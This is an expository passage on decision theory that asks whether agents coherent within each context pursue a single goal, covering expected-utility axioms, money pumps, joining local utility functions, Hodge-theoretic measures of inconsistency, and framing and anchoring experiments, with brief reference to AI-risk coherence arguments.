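# Coherence within contexts and coherence across them: whether locally consistent agents pursue a single goal

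## Coherence, contexts and goals

Decision theory is the study of how an agent's preferences, beliefs and choices fit together, where an agent is anything that chooses, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. On the standard account, a rational agent chooses as if it had assigned a number to every possible outcome and always took the option with the highest number on average. Many agents fit this account within each kind of situation but not across them, because they value the same things differently in different kinds of situation. It is an open question in decision theory and the theory of agency whether such an agent still pursues a single goal, and whether skill at long plans would force it to adopt one.

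### Preference and utility

A preference is a comparison between two options, and theorists define it in two ways. Many economists treat it as a disposition to choose, so someone who prefers tea to coffee takes the tea when both are on offer. Most philosophers treat it as a judgment that one option is better, which explains the choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a person can easily have a preference in the first sense but not the second. Someone who has to choose will always choose something, and so always has a preference in the economists' sense. But they may have no judgment about whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more to reach the age of sixty.

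In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out conditions on preferences among options, including lotteries, which yield one outcome or another with known probabilities. Decision theorists now usually state these conditions as four axioms.

- Completeness: of any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, also likes C at least as much as A.
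- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, then some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. No outcome is so bad that the agent would refuse every gamble containing it, however small the chance. People who doubt this about death will still cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill.
- Independence: if the agent likes B at least as much as A, this stays true after someone mixes the same chance of a third outcome into both.

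The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function *u*, which assigns a number to each outcome, such that the agent always ranks lotteries by their expected utility. A lottery's expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by the outcome's probability: EU = Σ *p*(*o*) · *u*(*o*).

The axioms have critics, and the Allais paradox is a famous counterexample to Independence. Many people choose $2,400 for certain over a gamble with 33 chances in 100 of $2,500, 66 of $2,400 and 1 of nothing. When the 66 chances of $2,400 are removed from both options, many of the same people prefer the chance of $2,500. Independence forbids this pair of choices because the removed part was common to both options.

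We can derive an agent's utilities from her choices involving lotteries. Suppose a traveller ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam. We assign Amsterdam a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1. We then offer her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between the other two cities, and vary the chance of Cardiff until she is indifferent. If that happens at 3/4, Bangkok's utility is 3/4 · 1 + 1/4 · 0 = 3/4. The 0 and the 1 were arbitrary. If we had assigned 1 to Amsterdam and 5 to Cardiff, Bangkok's utility would have been 4. This new scale is 4*u* + 1, where *u* is the original utility, and it implies the same choices. Any function *au* + *b*, with *a* positive, represents the same preferences as *u*, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit measure the same temperatures.

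So utility has no natural zero or unit. Two travellers may share the ranking and the 3/4 even though one would love to go to Cardiff and the other finds it only the least bad option, and their choices don't put their utilities on a common scale. Likewise, two utility functions that an observer infers from one person's choices in two separate settings have no common scale unless some further choice connects the settings.

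A theorist can start from utilities and derive what an agent should prefer, or start from preferences and derive the utilities (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*). Von Neumann and Morgenstern started from preferences, so their theorem doesn't show whether anything inside the agent computes *u*. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, similarly distinguishes a machine that contains an explicit utility function and calculates with it from one that only acts as if it did.

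### The money pump

The best-known reason for an agent to satisfy the axioms is that otherwise it may lose things it values and get nothing in return. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) opens with a professor in 1955 who is offered a full professorship at $5,000. She prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000, which pays much more. She prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to that, because it carries more prestige for slightly less money. For the same reason, she prefers the full professorship to the associate one, so her preferences run in a circle. The dean charges her $20 for each swap, and after three swaps she has her original contract and is $60 poorer. He can then start again. This is a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it with less than it started with.

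A professor who knows the whole scheme in advance can escape this version. She foresees that she would accept the last swap, so agreeing to the second would leave her in her original post, having paid the bribes. She prefers the assistant professorship to that, so she refuses the second swap.

Gustafsson repairs the argument by moving the payment to the start. Suppose the dean first asks for a small fee to let her keep the full professorship and make no more offers. If she refuses, he will offer her the associate post, and if she refuses that too, the assistant post. She reasons backwards from the last offer, where she would swap the full professorship for the assistant post. The middle offer is therefore a choice between associate and assistant, and she would take associate. So the first offer is a choice between the full professorship minus a small fee and the associate post. She prefers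 the full professorship even with the fee, so she pays to keep a post she could have kept for free.

Gustafsson defends arguments of this kind for Completeness, Transitivity and Independence. For Continuity he finds only an argument that comes close, in which an agent would pay a penny to avoid some outcome no matter how small its chance. Bales points out that this agent suffers no guaranteed loss.

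### An official with two jobs

The professor's trouble comes from one set of preferences that she applies to every offer. A ranking can also change with the situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a car buyer who compares cars A and B on speed, B and C on safety, and A and C on beauty. The philosopher Larry Temkin has argued that nothing obliges such a buyer to have transitive preferences. Another philosopher, John Broome, would reply that if the comparison changes how the buyer sees the car, a full description of the option should mention that, and otherwise the car's desirability should stay the same.

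A *context* is a kind of situation that can change how an agent ranks options, such as a frame, a domain, a task or a role. A change in the facts alone does not create a new context. For example, someone who carries an umbrella only on wet days uses the same ranking of outcomes in all weather (dry is better than soaked, and empty hands are better than full ones).

Suppose a public official approves safety spending in two jobs. She spends up to $2 million per life saved on the roads and up to $8 million in a clinic. She is consistent within each job. On the roads, her ceiling for saving three lives is $6 million, so she will approve a crossing that saves three lives for $5 million and reject it at $7 million. In the clinic, her ceiling for three lives is $24 million.

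If *L* is the number of lives saved and *M* is the number of millions of dollars spent, her choices on the roads fit the utility function 2*L* − *M*, and those in the clinic fit 8*L* − *M*. If she also judges risky schemes by their expected lives saved and dollars spent, she satisfies all four axioms in each job. Each formula is a *local utility function*, one that fits an agent's choices in one context. The 2 and the 8 are her *exchange rates*, the amount of one good she gives up for a unit of another, here in millions of dollars per life.

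No single utility function of lives and dollars fits her choices in both jobs. On the roads, she turns down a scheme that saves one life for $5 million, so "one life saved, $5 million spent" must have a lower utility than "nothing saved, nothing spent". In the clinic, she accepts the same scheme, so the first outcome must have a higher utility than the second. Her choices show *context-bound coherence*, which means that a utility function fits her choices within each context, but no single function over the same outcomes fits them in all contexts. *Global coherence* would require one utility function over outcomes that fits her choices in every context.

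The dean's trick would fail within either office, because neither of the official's rankings contains a cycle. She is consistent in each job but has no common exchange rate between them, so shifting money from the clinic to the roads could save more lives for the same total spending. Her case differs from one that Bales considers, in which AI systems might act like maximizers only in the situations they are most likely to meet and depart from the axioms elsewhere.

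### Three senses of having one goal

People who ask whether she is one agent with one goal may have any of three claims in mind, and often don't distinguish between them. The first is that a single utility function matches her behaviour. The second is that she behaves the way theorists expect maximizers to behave. The third is that she contains one represented goal, which is something in her mind that stands for the outcome she is after and that she uses in deciding.

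It is very easy to fit a utility function to an agent's behaviour if we may describe outcomes as we like. Bales gives the example of an agent that trades an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot and the carrot for an apple, paying a penny each time. This agent can be maximizing utility at every step, without circular preferences, if it values a banana at time 1 above an apple at time 1, a carrot at time 2 above a banana at time 2, and an apple at time 3 above a carrot at time 3. More generally, we can assign positive utility to each action an agent in fact takes and zero to everything else. Any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, since the agent might rate exactly that history above all others. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) reaches the same conclusion and credits the AI researcher Rohin Shah with the point.

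Fitting a single goal to the official's choices takes less contrivance than fitting one to the fruit trader's. If we count lives saved on the roads (*R*) separately from lives saved in the clinic (*C*), 2*R* + 8*C* − *M* fits every decision she has made in either job. This amounts to global coherence only if a life saved on a road and a life saved in a clinic are different outcomes. Gustafsson would treat two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. That rule stops us from redescribing outcomes at will, but applying it to the official requires a view about what rationality requires in her case, which the four axioms do not supply.

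Even if we accept the formula, the official's record doesn't show whether she would trade off the two budgets against each other. A maximizer of 2*R* + 8*C* − *M* with authority over both would move money into the clinic unless the roads saved at least four times as many lives per dollar. This is *global goal pursuit*: steering towards the same outcomes in every context, including by moving resources between contexts and planning across them. But the official may work from two manuals, one in each office, each with its own ceiling and a rule that money never crosses from one budget to the other. She would then decline any transfer, however large the gain. An observer could still fit one function to everything she does by subtracting an enormous penalty from any outcome that involves a transfer. Yet she would not be steering towards anything across the two jobs, and only the observer would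 have represented the function.

Her behavior also doesn't necessarily show what she is trying to do. If she had a new pair of manuals with equal ceilings and precise instructions for transfers, she might act just like a maximizer while only looking up numbers. Or she might sincerely aim to save as many lives as she can, but keep the original, unequal ceilings because she has never compared them.

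*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound but holds that he overlooks a connection between useful models and behaviour. When it is useful to model something as a maximizer, its behaviour will tend to look goal-directed. This seems right, but it depends mostly on the model being useful, and a utility function that needs a new clause after every surprise predicts nothing in advance. Bales therefore thinks that the claim "this system maximizes expected utility" is informative only with limits on which utility functions are allowed (simple ones, for example) and on what the system may believe. Those limits have to come from knowledge of the particular agent.

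Interest in this question comes largely from forecasts about powerful AI, which often assume that a system holds one goal in all situations. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) reconstructs the reasoning behind them. Whatever an agent cares about, it does best to assign consistent values and maximize their expected sum. On this argument, advanced AI will tend to pursue certain favoured outcomes consistently, which is dangerous if it is competent and the outcomes are wrong. People, however, plan across many parts of life and seem to have no such goal. In the forum post *contra strong coherence*, the pseudonymous Dragon God argues that neither humans nor other animals behave as if they maximized a single fixed utility function over states of the world. Dragon God instead describes values as "contextual influences on decision making", drawing on shard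 theory, which treats values as learned influences that are each active only in certain contexts. Dragon God calls all this low-confidence speculation, and one commenter replied that a capable enough system would examine its own disorganized influences and refine them into something more like a utility function. Others expect the pressure toward a single goal to come from long plans, which run through many contexts and may need one standard throughout.

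## When one utility function fits every context

Whether a single utility function fits an agent's choices depends first on which outcomes we treat as the same. The official's record fits 2*R* + 8*C* − *M* only if we treat lives saved in her two jobs as different outcomes. Once we have settled on a description of the outcomes, it is a mathematical question whether her local utility functions combine into one and, if they don't, how large the misfit is.

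### Writing the context into the outcome

Any behaviour can be described as maximizing a utility function, since we can always assign utility to exactly what the agent does. Let *h* be everything that has happened to the agent so far, and define *U*(*h*, *a*) as 1 if *a* is the action the agent would take after *h*, and 0 if it isn't. The agent gets 1 at every step, which is the most it could get, so it maximizes *U*. (If some other action would keep the agent running for longer, and so let it collect more 1s later, we can set the utility of every step after its first deviation to 0.) The same construction works for a robot that twitches for ever and pursues no goal.

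*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reduces Shah's objection to inferring goals from coherence to two premises: any behaviour maximizes some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed. So maximizing some utility function doesn't make an agent goal-directed. Shah was answering Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who had argued that sufficiently optimised agents will appear coherent. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) broadly sides with Shah but finds the issue more complex than he suggests. Its author later lost confidence in the two definitions the post relies on, but still stood by its main point.

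For the official, *U* would be a list with one entry per decision, such as 1 for rejecting this crossing and 1 for approving that scanner. We could use *U* to predict a decision only if we already knew what she would decide. The formula 2*R* + 8*C* − *M* is much better because it implies that she will turn down a crossing that saves one life for $3 million, even if nobody has ever offered her one at that price.

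Theorists also redescribe outcomes for good reasons. The people in the Allais paradox violate Independence if we always treat "winning nothing" as the same outcome. But winning nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 may bring regret that losing a long shot does not. If we count these as two outcomes, the violation disappears. So we can't forbid redescription altogether, and we need a rule for when it is legitimate.

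Broome's rule, like Gustafsson's, relies on rational requirements of indifference. A theorist may treat two outcomes as distinct only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The rule therefore doesn't allow a theorist to distinguish a banana at time 1 from a banana at time 2 in the previous section's fruit trader example, since the momentary delay seems to give nobody a reason to prefer either.

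The official is a harder case. If a death on the road and a death in the clinic are equally bad, and nothing else about them matters, then rationality requires her to be indifferent between preventing one and preventing the other, and her two ceilings are incoherent. But someone might argue for putting patients first because the clinic has taken them into its care, or because drivers accept some risk when they set out. If either is a good reason, the outcomes are different and she may be globally coherent after all. Broome's rule isn't enough to establish which view is right. A follower of Hume who thinks that reason never determines what to prefer can't use the rule at all, and is left with axioms that almost any behaviour satisfies.

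### Motives that vary and motives that refer

The economist Amartya Sen described a dinner guest who, out of politeness, never takes the largest slice of cake and takes the second largest instead. When he is offered a large, a medium and a small slice, he takes the medium one. When he is offered only the medium and the small, he takes the small one. No ranking of slices fits his choices, because he has chosen medium over small and small over medium, but he isn't confused.

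Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, explain this guest without treating him as irrational. On their account, an agent sees each option as a bundle of properties, and a *motivational salience function* specifies which of those properties matter to the agent in each context. One fixed preference relation ranks bundles of properties, and the agent chooses the option whose salient properties rank highest. A context can be as narrow as a single menu, or can include surroundings such as background music.

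Context can enter this account in two ways. An agent's motivation is *context-variant* if the properties that matter to the agent change from one context to another. It is *context-related* if these properties include facts about the context, or about how an option compares with the others available.

Dietrich and List illustrate the difference with guests choosing from a fruit basket. Polite Pauline avoids taking the last fruit of its kind, and otherwise takes the largest. She cares about size and politeness in every context, so her motivation is context-related but not context-variant. Chocoholic Coco will take any fruit unless there is a chocolate-covered one, whose smell makes him hungry, so that he takes the largest fruit he can. His motivation is context-variant because he cares about size only in some contexts. Weak-willed William behaves like Pauline until he smells chocolate, and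 then takes the largest fruit even if it is impolite, so his motivation is both context-related and context-variant.

Either kind of motivation could explain everything the official has done, including her two ceilings. Perhaps she always considers lives, money and whether her employer owes the person a duty of care, and gives a life four times as much weight when that duty exists. Or perhaps she meets patients and their families in the clinic but sees only spreadsheet totals when she works on roads, so things that move her in one office never occur to her in the other.

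The two stories predict different choices in a new case. Suppose that a roads scheme would protect her department's own repair crews, to whom it owes a duty of care. If she cares about the duty, she should pay up to $8 million per life. If only the clinic brings certain considerations to mind, she will probably stay at $2 million. She may also react differently when somebody points out the gap, since she can give the duty as her reason in the first story but may be surprised in the second.

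Dietrich and List note that different explanations of the same choices can make different predictions about new contexts. To decide between explanations, they would also allow evidence other than choices, such as what people say about their reasons. They suggest that people may be more aware of how they see the options than of what made them see the options that way. So the official could probably report that she thinks about families when she is in the clinic, without knowing that the waiting room is the cause.

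They also require that if we claim an agent cares about different things in two contexts, we point to a difference between the contexts that could account for it. We can always avoid the claim by treating every property as salient in every context, since one enormous fixed set of motives can then reproduce any pattern of choices that a changing set produces. But the agent would have to keep all of those properties in mind at every choice, which is psychologically implausible.

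Dietrich and List object to keeping the classical theory by building the salient properties into the options, because an observer doesn't know in advance how the agent sees an option, and the same agent may see it differently on another day. Treating a slice of cake as a different option when someone adds a larger one to the plate also ignores the plain sense in which it is still the same slice.

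They also prove that writing the context into the outcome always works, which is a reason to distrust it. This method replaces each option *x* with the pair (*x*, *K*), where *K* is the context in which the agent meets it. Every new option then occurs in exactly one context, so choices in different contexts can't conflict. The same holds for contexts in the broader sense of offices or roles, provided the agent is coherent inside each one.

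### Joining local utility functions

Suppose we have fixed the outcomes and have a local utility function for each context. If two contexts share no options, we can always join their functions by using each one for its own context's options, and the result fits every choice in both contexts. But many joined functions fit equally well, because the two local functions have no common scale. Different scalings imply different choices between an option from one context and an option from the other, and the agent has never faced such a choice.

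If two contexts share one option, we can line up the zero points of their utility functions by adding a constant to one function so that both give that option the same utility. We can still choose the units of each function freely. If the contexts share two options, *a* and *b*, and the agent isn't indifferent between them, the units are fixed too. Calling the functions *u* and *v*, we must multiply *v* by (*u*(*b*) − *u*(*a*)) / (*v*(*b*) − *v*(*a*)). This number has to be positive, so the contexts must at least agree about which of the two options is better.

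A third shared option can produce a conflict that rescaling cannot remove. Suppose that in one context the utilities are *a* = 0, *b* = 1 and *c* = 0.5, and in another they are *a* = 0, *b* = 1 and *c* = 0.8. Both contexts rank *b* first, *c* second and *a* last, so an observer who saw only choices between certain outcomes would find no disagreement. But if the agent must choose between *c* for certain and a lottery with a 65% chance of *b* and a 35% chance of *a*, the lottery's expected utility is 0.65 in both contexts. The agent therefore takes the lottery in the first context and *c* in the second. Rescaling cannot fix this, because matching the utilities of *a* and *b* across contexts already fixes both the zero point and the scale.

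The official's two formulas clash in the same way. "Nothing saved, nothing spent" has a utility of 0 in both, and "nothing saved, $1 million spent" has a utility of −1 in both, which puts the formulas on the same scale. But "one life saved, nothing spent" has a utility of 2 in the roads formula and 8 in the clinic formula.

If we count road lives and clinic lives as different outcomes, the clash disappears, but money still connects the two jobs. The joined function has to be 2*R* + 8*C* − *M*, up to a change of zero and unit, so a clinic life is worth four road lives. Now suppose we also separate the money, perhaps because the budgets come from different taxes and she may never move funds between them. Then *k*(2*R* − *M*ᵣ) + (8*C* − *M*꜀) fits her record for any positive *k*, where *M*ᵣ and *M*꜀ are the sums spent from the two budgets. If *k* = 1, she values a clinic life more than a road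 life, but if *k* = 5, a road life is worth 10 and a clinic life 8, so she would save the driver first. Since both values of *k* fit her record, we can't tell from her choices in the two jobs which life she would rather save.

When there are many contexts and each reveals only a few comparisons, it's easier to pool the comparisons than to rescale functions. The pooled comparisons form a relation, which contains every case where the agent's choices reveal that one option is at least as good as another. This relation usually leaves some pairs of options uncompared. In 1976 the economist Kotaro Suzumura proved that we can extend a relation to a complete and transitive ordering, keeping all of the original preferences and indifferences, if and only if it contains no loop with a strict preference. In such a loop, each option is at least as good as the next, the last is at least as good as the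 first, and at least one step is strict.

Suzumura's condition is weaker than transitivity. If an agent prefers A to B in one context and B to C in another, and never meets A and C together, the relation isn't transitive, because the comparison of A with C is missing. But we can add a preference for A over C without contradiction. The condition is stronger than a ban on loops in which every preference is strict. Someone who prefers tea to cocoa, but is indifferent between cocoa and coffee and between coffee and tea, has no such loop, yet no consistent ordering fits all three comparisons.

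The official gives opposite answers about the same pair of options, so comparing her two jobs pair by pair reveals the inconsistency. The theorem also covers cases that this check would miss, such as the car buyer's. Suppose that speed favours A over B, safety favours B over C, and beauty favours C over A. Each context contains only one comparison, so it is trivially coherent, and the buyer never contradicts himself about any pair. The inconsistency appears only when all three preferences are combined, because they form a cycle.

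With finitely many options, the ordering is simple to build. We group together options when the agent's choices imply that it is indifferent between them. A consistent agent's strict preferences between groups can't form a loop, so we can sort the groups from worst to best and use each group's position as its value. *A simple toy coherence theorem* uses this method for an agent that values final states. With infinitely many options, an ordering may exist that no utility function can represent. For example, someone may always prefer a longer life, even by a tiny fraction of a second, and use money only to break exact ties.

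When the options include lotteries, an ordering may also fail to fit any expected utility function. Suppose an agent prefers *b* to *a*, and give *a* a utility of 0 and *b* a utility of 1. In one context the agent is indifferent between *c* and an even chance of *a* or *b*, so *c* must have a utility of 0.5. In another it is indifferent between an even chance of *a* or *c* and a 30% chance of *b* with *a* otherwise. Half of *c*'s utility must then be 0.3, which makes *c*'s utility 0.6. These comparisons contain no loop, so Suzumura's theorem guarantees an ordering that respects them all. But any such ordering breaks one of the other axioms of expected utility, because no expected utility function can give *c* both values.

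### Measuring the misfit

Suzumura's condition is either met or not, so an agent whose contexts nearly agree fails it just as one whose contexts are unrelated does. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) provides a measure of how far apart the contexts are. Its method ranks things like films from ratings with many gaps, and checks whether the resulting ranking is meaningful. The method needs a number for each comparison, the margin by which one option beats another. The "voters" that supply these numbers can be people or the different criteria that one person uses.

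If the comparisons come from a single set of scores, every margin is a difference between two scores, so the margins around any loop sum to zero. In the same way, a walker who returns to her starting point has climbed as far as she has descended. The Hodge decomposition splits any set of margins into three parts. The *gradient* part comes from a single set of scores. The *curl* part consists of inconsistencies in loops of three options. The *harmonic* part is consistent in every loop of three but inconsistent around some longer loop. The three parts are orthogonal, so their squared sizes add up to the squared size of the whole.

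An agent might have four contexts, each containing one comparison. It prefers *a* to *b* by 2, *b* to *c* by 1, *c* to *d* by 1 and *d* to *a* by 1. The margins around the loop sum to 5. Any single set of scores implies margins that sum to 0, so the errors must sum to 5. The sum of their squares is smallest when we spread them evenly, at 1.25 per comparison. The best scores are *a* = 0.75, *d* = 0.5, *c* = 0.25 and *b* = 0.

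| Comparison | Agent's margin | Margin from the best scores | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* over *b* | 2 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| *b* over *c* | 1 | −0.25 | 1.25 |
| *c* over *d* | 1 | −0.25 | 1.25 |
| *d* over *a* | 1 | −0.25 | 1.25 |

The best scores get three of the four comparisons the wrong way round. The squares of the agent's margins sum to 7, of which the scores account for 0.75 and the errors for 6.25, so about 89% of the total is circular. An observer could still report the ranking *a*, *d*, *c*, *b* as the agent's "real" values, but even though it is the best ranking available, it would be nearly worthless. This is why Jiang and colleagues use the size of the error to judge how reliable a ranking is.

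Checking the options three at a time would not reveal the problem, because any three of them fit a single scoring perfectly. For example, *a* = 3, *b* = 1 and *c* = 0 match the first two rows. The agent never compares *a* with *c* or *b* with *d*, so there is no loop of three to check, and the whole inconsistency is harmonic.

One more question would reveal the inconsistency. Suppose we ask how much the agent prefers *a* to *c*, and the answer is *x*. The loop through *a*, *b* and *c* now sums to 3 − *x*, and the loop through *a*, *c* and *d* sums to *x* + 2. These sums always add up to 5, so they can't both be zero. Jiang and colleagues prove more generally that if the agent has compared every pair of options, or if loops of three fill in every longer loop, then consistency on all triples guarantees a single scoring. They point out that traders know a version of this result. When every pair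 of goods can be traded, a common price list exists if and only if no round of three trades makes a profit. For there to be no profit, the exchange rates around a loop have to multiply to 1, so their logarithms have to sum to 0, and the same method applies.

The guarantee fails if we know only which option wins each comparison and not by what margin. Suppose we add a fifth option *e* to the ring, and it beats the other four. Every loop of three consists of *e* and two neighbours, and each is transitive. But *a* still beats *b*, which beats *c*, which beats *d*, which beats *a*. With margins, the sums around the four loops of three would have to total 5, so at least one loop would have a nonzero sum and reveal the inconsistency.

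Inconsistencies are rarely hidden in this way in networks of random comparisons, unless the comparisons are of intermediate density. Jiang and colleagues give the example of ratings that Netflix released for a prize competition. Over 99% of the possible ratings were missing, yet at least one viewer had rated both films in all but 0.22% of pairs. But an agent's contexts aren't a random sample of comparisons. They group options of the same kind and leave few links between kinds, which seems likely to create long loops with no comparisons across the middle. If so, someone who tests an agent like the one in the table within each context and on a few triples may find nothing wrong.

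The method can miss disagreement between contexts, because when several voters compare the same pair, it averages their margins before it looks for loops. If we treat the official's two jobs as two voters with equal weight, the average of 2*L* − *M* and 8*L* − *M* is 5*L* − *M*. This average is itself a utility function, so the margins around every loop sum to zero and the decomposition finds no inconsistency. But for a scheme that saves one life for $5 million, her margin is −3 on the roads and +3 in the clinic. We have to measure this disagreement separately, by comparing each job's margins with the joint scores before averaging.

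The margins also need a common unit. Utilities inferred in separate contexts don't have one, and each context in the ring shares only one option with the next, which isn't enough to set one. We would have to measure every margin in something the agent values equally in all four contexts, such as the money it would pay to swap one option for the other. If the agent values money differently across contexts, the figure of 1.25 means very little.

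### Small worlds

All of this assumes that the list of outcomes is complete, but real lists never are. In the standard setup that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, an act and a state of the world together determine exactly one outcome. For example, leaving the umbrella at home when it rains leads to "wet". But getting wet on the way to a wedding is much worse than getting wet on the way home, so "wet" is itself a gamble on facts that the table omits. Leonard Savage, who published decision theory's other major theorem in 1954, called a simplified problem of this sort a *small world* and the full problem that contains it the *grand world*.

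*There are no coherence theorems* explains that von Neumann and Morgenstern took the agent's probabilities as given, whereas Savage constructed them from her preferences. Savage worried about small worlds because this construction can produce the wrong probabilities if the outcomes are too coarse. Suppose a household thinks a harsh winter and a mild one are equally likely, and values each load of firewood at 3 in a harsh winter and 1 in a mild one. They are therefore indifferent between getting one load if the winter is harsh and getting three if it is mild. An observer who lists only "loads of firewood" as outcomes will conclude that they think a harsh winter is three times as likely as a mild one. Their choices among such bets will fit this conclusion perfectly, so nothing inside the small world will show that it's false.

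Savage thought that small worlds would rarely mislead anyone in this way, but he admitted that he couldn't give a usable test for when they do. The danger seems greater for an agent with many contexts, because each context is a small world that has to fit into a larger one. The official may look incoherent only because we have left something out. If a national insurer refunds three-quarters of whatever the clinic spends, then $8 million of clinic money costs her city $2 million, and she has been paying the same real price for a life in both jobs. She has one ranking of outcomes, and only the facts differ between the offices. Now suppose that the insurer still pays its share but her ceiling is $8 million in both offices. The utility function 8*L* − *M*, where *L* is lives saved and *M* is millions of dollars spent, fits everything she does, so she looks globally coherent. But her city is paying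 up to $8 million for a life on the roads and no more than $2 million for one in the clinic.

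## How people's preferences vary with frame and domain

The official with two jobs is an invented case, so it doesn't show how many real people resemble her. Researchers have looked for her pattern in real people by varying the wording of a choice, the numbers people see just before it, and the part of life it belongs to.

### The disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people if nobody acted. One group of 152 students chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and a programme with a 1/3 chance of saving all 600 and a 2/3 chance of saving nobody, and 72% chose the certain programme. Another 155 students read the same story but chose between a programme under which 400 people would die for certain and a programme with a 1/3 chance that nobody would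 die and a 2/3 chance that 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain programme, although saving 200 people out of 600 is the same as letting 400 die.

Tversky and Kahneman explain the result with prospect theory, which says that people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each additional life saved or lost makes less difference than the one before. "Saved" sets the reference point at everyone dying, and "die" sets it at everyone living. This can reverse a choice. Suppose the value of saving *n* people is √*n* and the value of losing *n* people is −√*n*. Saving 200 for certain is worth 14.1, and a 1/3 chance of saving 600 is worth 8.2, so the certain option is better. But losing 400 for certain is worth −20, and a 2/3 chance of losing 600 is worth −16.3, so the gamble is better. Each frame has its own function of the number of people who live, and no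 single function fits both choices.

People are not perfectly coherent within a frame either. When Tversky and Kahneman offered $30 for certain or an 80% chance of $45, 78% of people took the $30. When they divided both chances by four, to 25% and 20%, only 42% still preferred the $30, which violates Independence in the same way as the Allais paradox. A third group faced a game with a 75% chance of ending at once with nothing. They had to choose in advance whether, if the game continued, they would get $30 for certain or an 80% chance of $45. This game offers the same overall chances as the second choice, 25% of $30 or 20% of $45, but 74% chose the $30. One participant in ten played for real money.

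Each of these students answered only one version, so the results show a difference between groups and not a reversal in any one person. In the disease problem, 72% chose the certain programme when it was worded as lives saved, and 22% chose it when it was worded as deaths. If the two groups were alike, at least 50% of students would have switched from the certain programme when the wording changed from lives saved to deaths, even if everyone who would choose it under the deaths wording would also choose it under the other.

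Later studies usually find a smaller effect. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated the disease problem with 6,344 people in 36 samples and found the effect again. *Online panels in social science research* compared several online samples. Among workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, 73.7% chose the certain programme in the gain frame and 41.0% in the loss frame, a gap of 33 points. Rachev, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic*, gave the problem to 88,181 people in 47 countries in the spring of 2020. The effect was larger than in Klein and colleagues' data, and its size varied substantially between countries.

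The effect reveals two rankings only if people take the two descriptions to mean the same thing. "200 people will be saved" does not mention the other 400, so a reader may take it to mean that at least 200 will live, and may likewise take "400 people will die" to mean at least 400 deaths. Someone who reads the options this way can choose differently under each description because their beliefs about the facts differ, while their ranking of outcomes stays the same. Most earlier studies found that the effect disappeared when the descriptions covered all 600 people.

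In *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, DeKay (2026) asked 1,697 American adults about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. With the standard wording, people chose the gamble 23.8% of the time in the gain frame and 47.5% in the loss frame. When both options had complete descriptions, the figures were 25.0% and 34.9%. The gap fell from about 24 points to about 10, which suggests that more than half of the usual effect comes from what the wording leaves out. DeKay's earlier study also found a remaining gap, but with only 97 people in the relevant comparison, against 477 here. In the model that best explains the remaining gap, "400 people will not be saved" is less extreme than "no people will be saved". On this account, people respond to how strong the words sound as well as to the number of deaths.

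### Arbitrary prices in a sensible order

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), showed 55 business students six products and asked whether they would buy each one at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay, knowing that their answers might lead to a real purchase. Those whose numbers were in the top fifth offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16. The irrelevant number, known as an anchor, greatly changed how much students would pay but not how they ranked similar products, since more than 95% valued the keyboard above a trackball and a highly rated wine above a lower-rated one.

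The same thing happened with an unpleasant noise, which has no market price. Ninety students heard a sample and considered whether they would listen again for a sum made from the first three digits of their social security number. They then named the payment they would need for noises of 100, 300 and 600 seconds. Students with low numbers asked for $3.55 on average and those with high numbers for $5.76, but both groups wanted more money for longer noises. In a similar experiment, the ratios between a person's prices for different lengths did not depend on the anchor. So the anchor seems to change how much money a person wants for listening to a noise, but not how they compare one noise with another.

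The order of the questions also mattered. Students who started with the shortest noise asked for $3.78 to hear it for 100 seconds, and raised their price as the noises got longer. Students who started with the longest noise asked for $5.16 for it, then lowered their price to $3.65 for 300 seconds. Each student's prices looked reasonable on their own, but the first group wanted more for 100 seconds than the second wanted for 300.

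At the end, the students ranked the noise among ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus by a few seconds or buying spoiled milk. The anchor had no detectable effect on this ranking. This complicates the idea of using money as a common unit for preferences in different contexts, because the students had a fairly stable sense of how bad the noise was compared with other nuisances, but the dollar value they put on it depended on a government identification number.

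Ariely and colleagues suggest that people begin with a range of acceptable prices rather than an exact value. Someone might be willing to pay anywhere from $5 to $30 for an ordinary bottle of wine. If a seller asks for $25, she may agree for no good reason, but she then tries to keep later choices consistent with that one. A rare wine must be worth more than $25 to her, because she has already accepted that price for an ordinary one. If she remembered all her past choices and made each new one consistent with them, her preferences would be transitive however arbitrary her first choice was. This is a serious problem for inferring values from consistency, since the consistency may come from memory.

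The size of the anchoring effect is uncertain, though. Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated one of the noise experiments and reported in 2014 that the effect was much weaker. Even in Ariely and colleagues' own version, only the 50-cent anchor made a clear difference. Students who saw it asked for 60 cents on average, compared with 40 cents for those who saw a 10-cent anchor and 44 cents for those who saw no anchor.

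### Judging one category at a time

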